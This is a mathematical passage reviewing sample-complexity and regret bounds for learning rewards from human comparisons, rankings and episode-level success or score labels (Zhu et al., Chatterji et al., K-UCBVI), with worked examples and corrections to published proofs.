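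The *Bradley-Terry model*, the usual model of comparisons from the first section, gives the probability that one item is preferred to another as the logistic function of their difference in reward. With linear rewards, it is the two-category softmax model applied to the difference x = φ(a_1) − φ(a_0) instead of a single feature vector. Anything the two items have in common cancels, so we cannot tell from a comparison whether both were good or both were bad.

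Choosing the best of m items works the same way, with probability exp(w·φ(a_i)) / Σ_j exp(w·φ(a_j)) for item i. Let w = (2, 1) and take three runs with features (0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2). Their rewards are 1.6, 1.3 and 0.4, so they are chosen as best with probabilities 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends this to full rankings. The person picks the best item, removes it, and repeats this with the rest until all are ranked. After the first run is removed, the person picks the second over the third with probability 0.71, so the ranking 1, 2, 3 has probability 0.49 × 0.71 = 0.35.

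A best-of-m choice is therefore a label with m categories, but it has far fewer unknowns than a score on m levels. On a scale, one feature vector φ(τ) has to produce K different logits, which takes K−1 free weight vectors. In a list, the items bring their own features, and one shared vector is enough. With 4,096 features, a four-level scale has 12,288 unknown weights, while a choice among four answers has 4,096, as does a choice among nine. (Zhu and colleagues write K for the number of items in a list, so their K-wise results are not about K-level scales.)

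### The estimation bounds

For n compared pairs, let S be the average of xxᵀ. The error ‖ŵ − w*‖_S is then the root-mean-square error in the reward difference over these pairs. The first section gave the bound of Zhu and colleagues for invertible S. Their lemma also covers other cases: for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**‖ŵ − w*‖_(S+λI) ≤ C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).**

The proof uses the gradient-and-curvature argument from the previous section. The λ term makes the matrix invertible when the pairs leave some direction untested.

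The lemma gives κ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B) for features of length at most 1, but the proof correctly uses κ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), because the difference of two such vectors can have length 2 and the logits can therefore reach 2B. At B = 2 the two values are 9.5 and 56.6, and since the sufficient number of labels grows with κ², the lemma's value understates that number by a factor of 35.

C is an unspecified universal constant, but the tools in the proof are precise enough to replace it. For invertible S and λ = 0, they give

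‖ŵ − w*‖_S ≤ κ(√d + √(2 log(1/δ))) / (2√n).

With d = 7, n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.17 for B = 0.5 and 1.86 for B = 2.

For n rankings of m items, S averages xxᵀ over all m(m−1)/2 pairs in each list. One can fit w either by maximising the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the full rankings, or by splitting each ranking into its pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model as though the pairs were separate judgements. InstructGPT used the second method. The comparison of bounds below omits λ and the confidence level.

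| Judgement | Free weights | Bound on the error, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two items | d | e^(2B) √(d/n) |
| Ranking of m items, full likelihood | d | m² e^(4B) √(d/n) |
| Ranking of m items, split into pairs | d | e^(2B) √(d/n) |
| Best of m items | d | m e^(4B) √(d/n) |

The factor e^(4B) appears because the curvature between two items contains the product of their choice probabilities, each of which can be as small as e^(−2B)/m. The m² comes from the bound on the gradient.

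The proofs for rankings contain a gap. Zhu and colleagues collect the random part of the gradient in a vector with one entry for every pair in every list, and claim that its squared length is at most of order m²(d + log(1/δ)). But the squared length grows with n. With m = 2 and equal rewards, every entry is +1/2 or −1/2, so the squared length is n/4. Their proof for pairs avoids this mistake by bounding the trace of the matrix that multiplies the vector. The same step repairs the ranking proofs and leaves both bounds unchanged.

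Zhu, Jordan and Jiao derive the best-of-m bound for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's choices. The bound also applies to category labels if we treat the K categories of one trajectory as K artificial items. Item i has Kd features, with φ(τ) in the i-th block and zeros elsewhere, and the shared weight vector concatenates w_0 to w_(K−1). Converted to the norm ‖D‖_S of the previous section, the bound is of order K² e^(4B) √(d/n). The direct derivation in that section gave K e^(2s) √(d/n), which is better by a factor of K and has a smaller exponent.

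### What a ranking is worth

In the table, the bound for the full likelihood gets worse as lists get longer, and the bounds favour splitting. But Zhu and colleagues suspect that the m² in their bound is loose, and point out that maximum likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. Original calculations show how loose the m² is.

When all items have equal rewards, the large-sample covariance of the full-likelihood estimate is 2/(m − H_m) times S⁻¹/n, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The factor is 8(m+1)/(3m(m−1)) for the split estimate and 4 for a single pair. Dividing 4 by each factor gives the number of independent comparisons equivalent to one ranking.

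| Items ranked | Pairs in the list | Worth with full likelihood | Worth when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Longer lists therefore reduce the error, and splitting them into pairs loses only a little information. The loss in variance is 6% for four items and 14% for nine, and approaches a third for very long lists. In simulations with three Gaussian features and up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues also found that the full likelihood gave a smaller error, and that the gap was wider at m = 9 than at m = 4. A more serious risk of splitting is overconfidence. Treating the 36 pairs from nine items as independent makes the calculated variance too small by a factor of (m+1)/3, or 3.3.

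The exponent 4B is also too large for big samples. A Plackett-Luce ranking has the same distribution as sorting the items by reward plus independent Gumbel noise. Comparisons between pairs with no item in common are therefore independent, so a ranking of m items contains at least as much information as ⌊m/2⌋ separate pairs. This limits the large-sample error to √(κd/(n⌊m/2⌋)), where κ is the constant for pairs. The person also picks each item only once per ranking, which limits the mean squared gradient to (m−1)d/(2n) for finite n. The bound on the average error then grows with √m instead of m², although the factor e^(4B) remains.

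Zhu and colleagues' formula for the large-sample variance of the full-likelihood estimate gives half the true value, because their information matrix counts each pair twice and omits the factor 1/2 that corrects for this. At m = 2, where the two methods are identical, the printed formulas give them different variances. The conclusion that maximum likelihood is more efficient does not depend on the formula.

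### Why the highest fitted reward can be a bad choice

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has four actions and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The data contain n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and a single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The last column below shows the fitted rewards for large n when a₂ wins that single comparison.

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
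| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ determine the second weight accurately, but only the single comparison informs the first. The worse action, a₂, wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the likelihood keeps increasing as the first weight grows, and only the norm bound B = 2 limits the fitted weight, to 1.36. A greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest fitted reward, then chooses a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄. Its average loss is therefore about 0.27 for large n, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it.

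The weight error still goes to zero, as the theorem guarantees. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but that weight affects only one of the n comparisons, so at n = 10,000 it adds 0.024 to ‖ŵ − w*‖_S. Zhu and colleagues simulated the problem 100 times for each of several values of n between 10 and 500, and found that the weight error shrank as n grew but the loss of the greedy policy did not.

Their theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the average loss for every n above 1, but the proof assumes n > 500. The bound also holds for smaller n. The fitted first weight is positive whenever a₂ beats a₃ and a₁ wins at most 80% of its comparisons with a₂, and this happens often enough to keep the average loss above 0.1.

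### Pessimism and coverage

The remedy is *pessimism*: rate each policy by the lowest reward that the confidence set allows, and choose the policy with the best rating. Let f be the radius of the confidence set from the estimation theorem, and let φ(π) be the average feature vector of policy π over prompts. The rating is

ŵ·(φ(π) − v) − f √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v)).

The vector v is a reference point that the user chooses. It is there because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

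In the counterexample, v = 0 and the explicit constant above give f = 14.1/√n at 95% confidence, counting only the two features that vary. At n = 10,000 the penalty is 0.14 for a₄ and zero for a₃. For a₁ and a₂ it is about 14 for any n, because a single comparison connects them to the reference point. The pessimistic policy therefore picks a₃ and loses 0.1. From roughly n = 20,000, the rating of a₄ is typically positive, and the policy picks a₄, the best action.

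The general guarantee follows in two steps. When the confidence set contains w*, no policy's rating exceeds its true reward (both measured relative to v). The chosen policy also has at least as high a rating as the best policy π*, so its loss is at most the gap between the true reward of π* and the rating of π*. This gives

**loss ≤ 2f √((φ(π*) − v)ᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹(φ(π*) − v)).**

The square root is the *coverage term*. It involves only the best policy, so the data need not cover bad ones. This is not true of a greedy policy, because its loss also depends on the error for the greedy policy itself. If the data do not cover the best policy, the same bound holds relative to any other policy that they do cover.

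The choice of v can determine whether pessimism succeeds. Zhu and colleagues illustrate its use with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels in every comparison, so with v = 0 the coverage term grows without limit as λ goes to zero, whereas with v = (1, 0) it is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the most common feature vector in the data. In their own counterexample that vector is (1, 0, 0), since a₂ takes part in every comparison. With this v the large penalty falls on a₃ and a₄ instead of a₁ and a₂, and the pessimistic policy always picks a₁ or a₂, with a loss of at least 1.0. This is consistent with the theorem, because the coverage term is then about √n and the bound no longer shrinks. Pessimism succeeds in the counterexample only because v = 0 happens to put the large penalty on the worse pair of actions, when the data contain very few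 comparisons between the two pairs.

In language-model training, caution usually takes the form of a penalty instead. The standard objective, as Liu and colleagues describe it, subtracts a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying such penalties. However, a reference policy that imitates the labelled data would favour a₁ and a₂ in the counterexample, so the penalty would not prevent the mistake.

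The guarantee for pessimism is close to the best possible. Zhu and colleagues show that every method has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) over problems whose coverage term is at most Λ. They construct d/3 prompts with three actions each. At every prompt, only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involves a₁, and a hidden sign determines whether a₁ or a₂ is best. If the rewards of these two actions differ by about Λ√(d/n), no method can reliably infer the signs from the data.

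This lower bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ. It does not show the dependence on κ, because the construction fixes B = 1. The stated range of n, from order dΛ² upwards, is too wide for this construction. The proof requires a reward difference below 1/(6d), which takes more than 12d³Λ² comparisons. A closer calculation of the weights' length reduces this only to order d²Λ².

All these results extend to comparisons of whole trajectories. If φ(τ) is a sum over H steps, each with features of length at most 1, the logits can reach 2HB. With H = 50 and B = 0.1, κ is about 22,000. Scaling φ(τ) to length 1 does not help, because the weights must then be larger to express the same rewards. The policy guarantee also requires the learner to know the transition probabilities, which determine what trajectories each policy produces.

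### Comparisons collected during learning

In the online setting, the learner can choose which trajectories to compare. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, let it run two policies per episode and ask which trajectory was better. With known transitions, their algorithm discards every policy that is clearly worse than another, given the current confidence set. It then runs the two remaining policies whose average features differ in the most uncertain direction. The regret, which counts the average loss of the two policies, is of order κd√N up to logarithmic factors. Because the transitions are known, this bound does not depend on the numbers of states and actions, whereas their bound for unknown transitions does.

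Like Zhu and colleagues' lemma, the definition of κ in this paper does not account for the fact that the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either vector. With this corrected, the theorem's explicit bound is about 750,000 for d = 7, B = 1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 20,000 over these 10,000 episodes. The bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after more than ten million episodes.

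Human judgements are usually more expensive than simulated runs, so it makes sense to count them separately. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether all reward functions in its confidence set roughly agree. It consults the person only if they disagree, asking for many comparisons of the trajectory with a fixed one and converting the share of wins into a reward. If the algorithm tolerates reward errors up to g, the number of comparisons for linear rewards is of order κ²d²/g², up to logarithmic factors. One factor of d comes from the number of trajectories that need judging, and the other from the number of repetitions for each. The number of episodes is the same as if the algorithm observed rewards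 directly.

The conversion requires a known link between reward differences and win probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when the link is unknown, even if there are only two candidate links, or when the link is a step function. With a step function, comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories. If A is better than B and B is better than C, that order does not determine whether a policy that always produces B is better than one that produces A or C with equal probability.

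Choosing comparisons badly can add exponentially many rounds. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study methods that favour answers with uncertain but possibly high rewards, under a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight β. One method draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy. Their example has three answers with rewards 1, 0 and 0. If the first round misses the best answer, the policy shifts towards the other two, whose rewards relative to the best one are still uncertain. The method then compares those two with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 0.16, the loss stays at 1/2 or more for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

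If each new answer is compared with one from a fixed reference policy and the reference answers are poor, the new answer almost always wins, so the label hardly distinguishes a good answer from a slightly better one. κ is large in this case. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the comparison answers improve as the policy does. Without the penalty, their regret bound for A separate answers is of order (A^(3/2) r_max^(3/2) + A² r_max)√N, up to logarithmic factors. With it, they report a rate of N^((β+1)/(β+2)).

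The bound is polynomial in r_max, whereas the fixed-data bounds of Zhu and colleagues are exponential in B. A learner that can choose its comparisons can therefore avoid the exponential factor, at least when the answers share no features. In this setting, the bound grows with the number of answers, A, instead of d.

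## A good-or-bad label after each episode: the result of Chatterji and colleagues

In the setting of Chatterji and colleagues, the learner makes one run of H steps in each of N episodes, and a person marks the run as a success or a failure. This takes less effort than a comparison, which requires the person to watch two runs. The probability that a run τ is a success is μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ is the logistic function and the unknown vector w has length at most B. The environment has X states and A actions, and the learner does not know how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The regret cannot exceed N, because each episode adds at most 1 to it.

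### When earlier labels determine later runs

Suppose a certain kind of run succeeds half the time. The learner tries it once, gives up if it fails, and tries once more if it succeeds. The average label is then 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Each label is unbiased, but the average is too low because the learner stops collecting labels after a bad one. Neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the gradient calculation for fixed trajectories covers this case.

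However, the learner completes each run before the person labels it. Given everything that happened earlier, the residual ε_t = y_t − μ(w·φ_t) therefore still has mean zero. A running sum of such terms is a *martingale*, and the sum that matters here is the random part of the gradient, g_t = Σ_(q<t) ε_q φ_q. A *self-normalised bound* measures g_t with a design matrix that contains the same trajectories,

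M_t = cI + Σ_(q<t) φ_q φ_qᵀ,

which is a sum, unlike the average S_n, and starts from a multiple c of the identity so that it is always invertible. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

g_tᵀ M_t⁻¹ g_t ≤ ½ log(1/δ) + ¼ log(det M_t / c^d).

The proof starts from a single residual ε, which has mean zero and lies in an interval of width 1, so the expected value of exp(xε) is at most exp(x²/8). For any fixed vector v, the expected value of exp(v·g_t − vᵀ(M_t − cI)v/8) therefore never increases with t. Averaging this quantity over Gaussian vectors v with covariance (4/c)I gives √(c^d/det M_t) × exp(2 g_tᵀM_t⁻¹g_t). This average starts at 1 and its expectation never increases, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

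The determinant is at most (c + t/d)^d, so the right-hand side grows like d log t. For d = 7, c = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the norm of g_t is at most 3.8. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) uses a bound of this type, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, for labels that are linear in the features.

### The algorithm

Before each episode, the learner takes four steps.

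1. It fits weights ŵ by minimising the total log-loss on all earlier labels plus |w|²/2. Because of the penalty, a minimum exists even when the successes and failures are perfectly separable.
2. It gives every trajectory the optimistic reward min{μ(ŵ·φ(τ)) + √κ β_t ‖φ(τ)‖, 1}. Here ‖φ‖ means √(φᵀM_t⁻¹φ) with c = κ, and β_t is the radius of the confidence set.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies and adds a second bonus to the reward for every state-action pair on the trajectory. The fewer visits a pair has had, the larger its bonus.
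4. It finds the policy with the highest expected optimistic reward under the estimated transitions, and runs it.

The first bonus applies to a whole trajectory and is large when φ(τ) points in a direction that earlier runs have hardly covered. Unlike a learner with fixed data, this learner can check its guesses. If a policy looks good only because of its bonus, running it produces a label where there is little data, and the bonus shrinks.

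The second bonus is min{2, 4√(L/visits)}, where L is about H log(XAH) + X log(8NH²) plus a smaller term for the confidence level. On the grid with 64 cells, four actions and 50 steps, L is about 1,700 for N = 10,000. The bonus for a state-action pair therefore stays at 2 until the pair has about 6,900 visits, but the average pair gets only 1,950 visits in 10,000 episodes.

### The regret bound and its terms

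Theorem 3.2 of Chatterji and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**Regret(N) ≤ Õ([H√((H+X)XA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))]√N + (H+X)HXA),**

where Õ hides constants and powers of logarithms.

The proof starts from the fact that, with high probability, the optimistic value of the best policy is at least its true value. The learner runs the policy with the highest optimistic value, so its regret in an episode is at most the gap between that policy's optimistic and true values. This gap consists of bonuses and chance fluctuations. A martingale inequality bounds the fluctuations, so the remaining step is to add up the bonuses.

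For the trajectory bonus this is the job of the *elliptical potential lemma*. Write x_t for ‖φ_t‖², the squared norm of the feature vector observed in episode t. The lemma states that

x_1 + … + x_N ≤ 2d log(1 + N/(κd)).

Adding φ_tφ_tᵀ to M_t multiplies its determinant by 1 + x_t, so the product of these factors is det M_(N+1)/κ^d. This is at most (1 + N/(κd))^d because the trace of M_(N+1) is at most κd + N. Since κ is at least 4, each x_t is at most 1/4, and therefore x_t ≤ 2 log(1 + x_t). Summing this inequality over t and applying the determinant bound proves the lemma.

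So the learner can't keep meeting unfamiliar trajectories. With d = 7, B = 1 and 10,000 episodes, the x_t sum to at most 79. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the norms themselves sum to at most √(79 × 10,000) = 889, or 0.089 per episode. Multiplying the sum of the norms by 2√κ β, once for the error in ŵ and once for the bonus, gives order √(κd) β√N. β is of order d³ + B^(3/2), which is where that factor in the theorem comes from.

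The terms with X and A arise because the transitions are unknown, and would disappear if the learner knew them. The factor H + X comes from L. The H accounts for all partial trajectories, because a state's value can depend on everything that came before it, and the X accounts for the possible ways to assign values to X states. The factor H in front arises because the total optimistic reward of a run can be as high as about 2H. The H² term covers the random difference between expected and actual transition bonuses, and the last term in the theorem covers the early visits to each pair, when its bonus is at its maximum.

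This part of the proof adds up the transition bonuses as if the visits to all state-action pairs totalled N, which is a slip, because N episodes of H steps contain about NH visits. The first term should therefore be H^(3/2)√((H+X)XA), which is always at least as large as H². The correction does not change the rate in N, but on the grid it raises the coefficient of √N, before constants and logarithms, from about 8,500 to 60,000.

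### Where d³ comes from

In a *linear bandit*, a one-step problem in which the expected label is linear in the features, the self-normalised bound gives a radius of order √d. Together with the elliptical potential lemma, this gives the standard regret bound of order d√N. The theorem's regret bound has a factor of d^3.5 in place of d.

Part of the difference comes from the curve of the logistic function. The radius is taken from Russac, Faury and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting*, who study one-step problems whose weights may change over time. They use the fact that the variance of a good-or-bad label, P(1 − P), is also the slope of μ. Where the curve is flat, a label carries little information but also little noise. Older bounds combine the largest possible noise with the smallest possible slope and get a regret of order κd√N. Weighting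 each trajectory by its actual variance reduces κ to √κ, which at B = 5 means 12.3 instead of 150.4. (Later bounds remove κ from the leading term.)

The price is a more complicated radius. If the penalty in the fit is λ|w|²/2, the noise bound ρ is roughly √λ/2 plus a term of order (d log N)/√λ, and the radius is

β = √λ (1 + B + √(1+B) ρ/√λ + ρ²/λ)^(3/2).

Chatterji and colleagues set λ = 1, which makes ρ of order d and β of order ρ³, hence d³. Russac and colleagues set λ = d log N. This makes ρ/√λ roughly constant, so β is only of order √(d log N) (1+B)^(3/2). With this λ and a design matrix that starts at κλI, the third term of the theorem becomes √κ d(1+B)^(3/2)√N, which has the same dependence on d and N as in the linear bandit.

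The cube also arises because the general formula allows the fitted weights ŵ to have any length. The further ŵ is from the true weights, the worse the slope at ŵ is as a guide to the slope at the true weights. Russac and colleagues show that in episodes where ŵ has length at most B, the radius √(1+2B)(√λ B + ρ) is enough, and this is linear in ρ. They recommend using this radius whenever the condition holds, but it cannot improve the theorem because nobody knows in advance when the condition will hold. The following values are for d = 7, B = 1, N = 10,000 and 95% confidence.

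| Penalty λ | Radius for any fitted weights | Radius if ŵ has length at most B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,270,000 | 188 |
| d log N ≈ 64 | 160 | 38 |

With the radius in the top left cell, the trajectory bonus throughout these 10,000 episodes is more than 28,000 times the length of φ(τ). Every trajectory with a feature vector longer than 1/28,000 therefore has an optimistic reward of 1 whatever its labels were, so the labels have practically no influence on what the learner does. The explicit bound on the label part of the regret falls below N, the largest possible regret, only after about 2.6 × 10²⁰ episodes, or a little over 200 million if λ = d log N. Both episode counts are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

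### Why the best policy needs a memory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward of a run is a sum of step rewards, and the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. With a single label for the whole run, the best action can also depend on what happened earlier in the run, even if the logit is a sum over steps.

Suppose that the robot arrives at the same last state after either a good start, which added 2 to the logit, or a bad start, which subtracted 2. It can take a safe action that adds nothing, or a risky one that adds 3 or −3 with equal probability. After the good start, the safe action succeeds with probability 0.88 and the risky one with probability 0.63. After the bad start, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.37. The robot should therefore take the safe action after a good start and the risky one after a bad start. If both starts are equally likely,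 this policy succeeds 62% of the time, while any policy that depends only on the current state succeeds 50% of the time.

This makes step 4 of the algorithm hard. A policy that may depend on the whole past must specify an action for every possible history, and the grid has about 10¹²⁰ sequences of 50 state-action pairs. The theorem bounds the regret of the optimistic policy but gives no practical way to find it.

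### A version that a computer can run

Chatterji and colleagues also analyse a variant with two further assumptions. The first is that features are *sum-decomposable*, meaning φ(τ) is a sum of vectors φ_h, one for each step. The planner can then replace the history with a running total of the logit. The trajectory bonus still does not split into per-step terms, because the norm of a sum is generally not the sum of the norms, so the variant uses √κ β Σ_h ‖φ_h‖ instead. By the triangle inequality, this is at least as large as the original bonus, so the reward remains optimistic. But it may be much too large, because contributions that would cancel in φ(τ) now add up.

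The second assumption, *explorability*, limits the size of the new bonus. It requires the feature vectors of different steps to be orthogonal and, for every unit vector v, some policy to achieve an average v·φ(τ) of at least a fixed ω > 0. The learner first builds a mixture of exploring policies. It repeatedly picks the direction the mixture covers least, treats progress in that direction as an ordinary reward, and adds the policy that a standard algorithm finds for that reward. Afterwards, it runs this mixture in episode t with probability t^(−1/3) and the optimistic policy otherwise.

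The leading term of the regret bound becomes

(√(κH) d/ω)(d³ + B^(3/2)) N^(2/3).

A simple trade-off explains the exponent. If the learner explores with probability t^(−a), exploration costs about N^(1−a) episodes, while the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix grows like t^(1−a) and the bonuses add up to order N^((1+a)/2). The two are equal at a = 1/3, which gives N^(2/3). Over a million episodes this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √N. (Bounding each bonus directly through that smallest eigenvalue gives √d in place of the factor d/ω's numerator, so the dependence on d is not the best possible.)

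In return, the planner finds a policy within ε of the optimistic one in polynomial time. It uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step over every state and every combination of three rounded running totals: the logit, the trajectory bonus and the transition bonus. The tables can still be too large to be practical. For H = 50 and ε = 0.1, even if each total is at most 100, its grid needs 30 million values, and the table for a single step would have over 10²⁴ entries.

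Explorability also fails whenever a feature is never negative, such as a count, a yes-or-no entry or a constant, because no policy can achieve a positive average in the direction −v that reduces it. Allowing the average to have either sign, and exploring both v and −v, would fix this. But the long state-action-step vector, one of the paper's two examples of features, would still fail. The sum of its entries for step 1 minus the sum of its entries for step 2 is zero on every run, so no amount of exploration covers that direction.

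The paper's experiment uses REINFORCE, which makes the actions of successful episodes more likely, instead of either of the paper's algorithms. It trains a small neural network on a 10 × 15 grid with 30-step episodes. The label is 1 if the agent spends the last three steps at the goal or next to it. The success rate, averaged over 40 repetitions, rises during training. This shows that one label per episode can be enough to learn a simple task, but it doesn't test the bonuses or the bound. The label is also a fixed function of the trajectory, so the probability of success given the trajectory is exactly 0 or 1, which no logistic model with finite weights can produce.

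### Labels that are a sum of step rewards

Efroni and colleagues had earlier studied a model in which the label is a number, the sum of the random rewards of all H steps. Each state-action pair has an unknown mean reward between 0 and 1, so there are XA unknown weights, and the features count how often the run visits each pair. Because the expected label in this model is a sum over steps, the best policy needs no memory. In the robot's last choice, the safe and the risky action would be equally good after either start.

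Estimation is simpler too, because least squares replaces the logistic fit and no κ appears. With known transitions, an optimistic algorithm has regret of order XAH√N, up to logarithmic factors. The elliptical potential lemma does not apply directly, because the algorithm's bonus depends on the average number of visits under a policy, while the design matrix contains the actual visits. Efroni and colleagues solve this with Jensen's inequality, by which the norm of an average is at most the average norm, and a martingale bound on the difference between the average norm and the norm of the actual visits.

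Optimistic planning is difficult even in this model, because the bonus is a convex function of the average visits, and maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general. Their solution is *Thompson sampling*, which adds Gaussian noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where there is less data, and plans as if the result were true. Each episode then requires only ordinary dynamic programming, but the regret rises to order (XA)^(3/2)H√N, or to X²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√N if the transitions are unknown and XA is at least H.

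We can compare the two models by dividing the sum by H, so that both labels lie between 0 and 1, and giving the logistic model one weight per state-action pair as well. On the grid, XA = 256. With known transitions, the coefficient of √N is 256 for the optimistic algorithm of Efroni and colleagues. In the label term of Chatterji and colleagues it is √κ × 256^3.5, or about 270 million times √κ. With the larger penalty λ, this second coefficient would be 256√κ(1+B)^(3/2). Most of the gap therefore comes from the choice of λ, and the rest comes from the logistic curve.

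Efroni and colleagues left open the problem of learning from labels that depend on the sum of rewards through a nonlinear function. Chatterji and colleagues solved it for the logistic function. Their algorithm keeps the same structure when extended from two categories to K.

### Success probabilities of any shape

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, allow the success probability to be any function from a known class, not just a logistic one. They mainly study comparisons of two trajectories, for which their algorithm's regret is of order √N times a polynomial in H and the complexity of the function class. They note that the algorithm carries over almost directly to one label per episode.

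The *eluder dimension* measures that complexity. A new trajectory is α-independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class have squared differences that sum to at most α² over the earlier ones but differ by at least α on the new one. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for a single α′ ≥ α, every trajectory is α′-independent of those before it. It limits how often the learner can make a large prediction error on a new trajectory after fitting the earlier ones. The elliptical potential lemma provides the same kind of limit for linear features.

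The eluder dimension of a class of linear functions is of order d, up to a logarithm. For functions such as μ(w·φ), Chen and colleagues bound it by order dr², where r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest slope. The largest slope of μ is 1/4, so r can be as large as κ/4, which makes r² about 1,400 at B = 5. The general theory covers the setting of Chatterji and colleagues, but it brings in the exponential dependence on B through the eluder dimension, whereas the specialised analysis has a factor of only √κ.

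## Scores on K levels after each episode: the K-UCBVI theorem and its proof

A score from 0 to K−1 can distinguish a robot that clears half the table from one that never starts, which a good-or-bad label may not do. Elahi and colleagues replace the binary label of Chatterji and colleagues with such a score and prove a regret bound for an algorithm they call K-UCBVI. The name comes from UCBVI, an earlier optimistic algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their paper first appeared in April 2025, then in the proceedings of the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference that June. The proceedings page lists no correction.

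The proof needs corrections, some of which are easy to make. But the theorem also assumes that the labelled runs cover all feature directions well, an assumption that can conflict with the goal of low regret.

### The algorithm

The learner knows the transition probabilities and is uncertain only about the reward, so the terms in X, A and H from Chatterji and colleagues' theorem do not appear. Labels follow the softmax model, feature vectors have length at most 1, and each weight vector w_i has length at most B/K. The K true weight vectors, joined end to end, form a single vector w* with Kd entries.

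Episode n has four steps.

1. The learner fits weights ŵ to the earlier scores by maximum likelihood, searching over all vectors of Kd numbers with length at most B.
2. For any trajectory τ, it calculates the expected score R̂(τ) under the fitted weights and adds a bonus b_n. If the sum exceeds K−1, it uses K−1 instead.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected value of this optimistic score. (In the first episode, it picks actions uniformly at random.)
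4. It runs the policy and receives a score.

As printed, the policy for episode n depends on the score from that same episode, which does not exist yet. Using only the first n − 1 scores corrects this and hardly changes the bounds.

The best policy may need memory for the same reason as with two categories. Step 3 therefore searches over policies that can depend on the whole history of the run, and Elahi and colleagues do not give an exact method for this search.

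### The two lemmas and the theorem

Write φ_j(τ) for the vector of Kd numbers that has φ(τ) in block j and zeros elsewhere, so that the logit of category j is w·φ_j(τ). Let Q_n be the average of (φ_j − φ_l)(φ_j − φ_l)ᵀ over the n labelled trajectories and all K² pairs of categories, and let λ_n be its smallest eigenvalue. The bounds also use three other quantities:

η = e^(−4B)/2,  C = log K + 2B,  h_n = C √(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

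C is the largest possible loss on a single label, and h_n is the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an average of n such losses. The curvature of the loss is at least η times Q_n because no logit exceeds B in absolute value, so each category has probability at least e^(−2B)/K.

Lemma 1 bounds the ordinary Euclidean distance between the fitted and true weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

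**‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ 2h_n/(ηλ_n).**

Lemma 2 converts this into a bound on the expected score. A change in the weights changes the score by at most 2K e^(4B) times the length of the change, so for every trajectory

**|R̂(τ) − R(τ)| ≤ 4K e^(4B) h_n/(ηλ_n).**

The right-hand side is the bonus b_n. Theorem 3 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**Regret(N) ≤ (16K e^(4B)/(ηλ)) C √(N log(12N/δ)/2) + 4K √(N log(18N log N/δ)),**

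where λ is the smallest of λ_1, …, λ_N.

The theorem follows from Lemma 2 by the same optimism argument as in the binary case. Apart from chance fluctuations, the regret in episode n is at most 2b_n, with one b_n for the error in R̂ and one for the bonus. If λ_n stays constant, b_n shrinks like 1/√n. The sum of 1/√n over N episodes is at most 2√N, so these bounds add up to order √N. The second term in the theorem covers the fluctuations. The factors of N inside the logarithms ensure that Lemma 2 holds in all N episodes at once.

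Elahi and colleagues point out that the growth with N matches the binary result of Chatterji and colleagues, and that both bounds are exponential in B. But the exponents are very different. B has the same meaning in both papers, because the difference w_1 − w_0 has length at most B when K = 2. The label term of Chatterji and colleagues contains √κ, which is at most 2e^(B/2). Theorem 3 contains e^(8B), with half of the exponent written explicitly and the other half coming from 1/η.

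### The grid experiments

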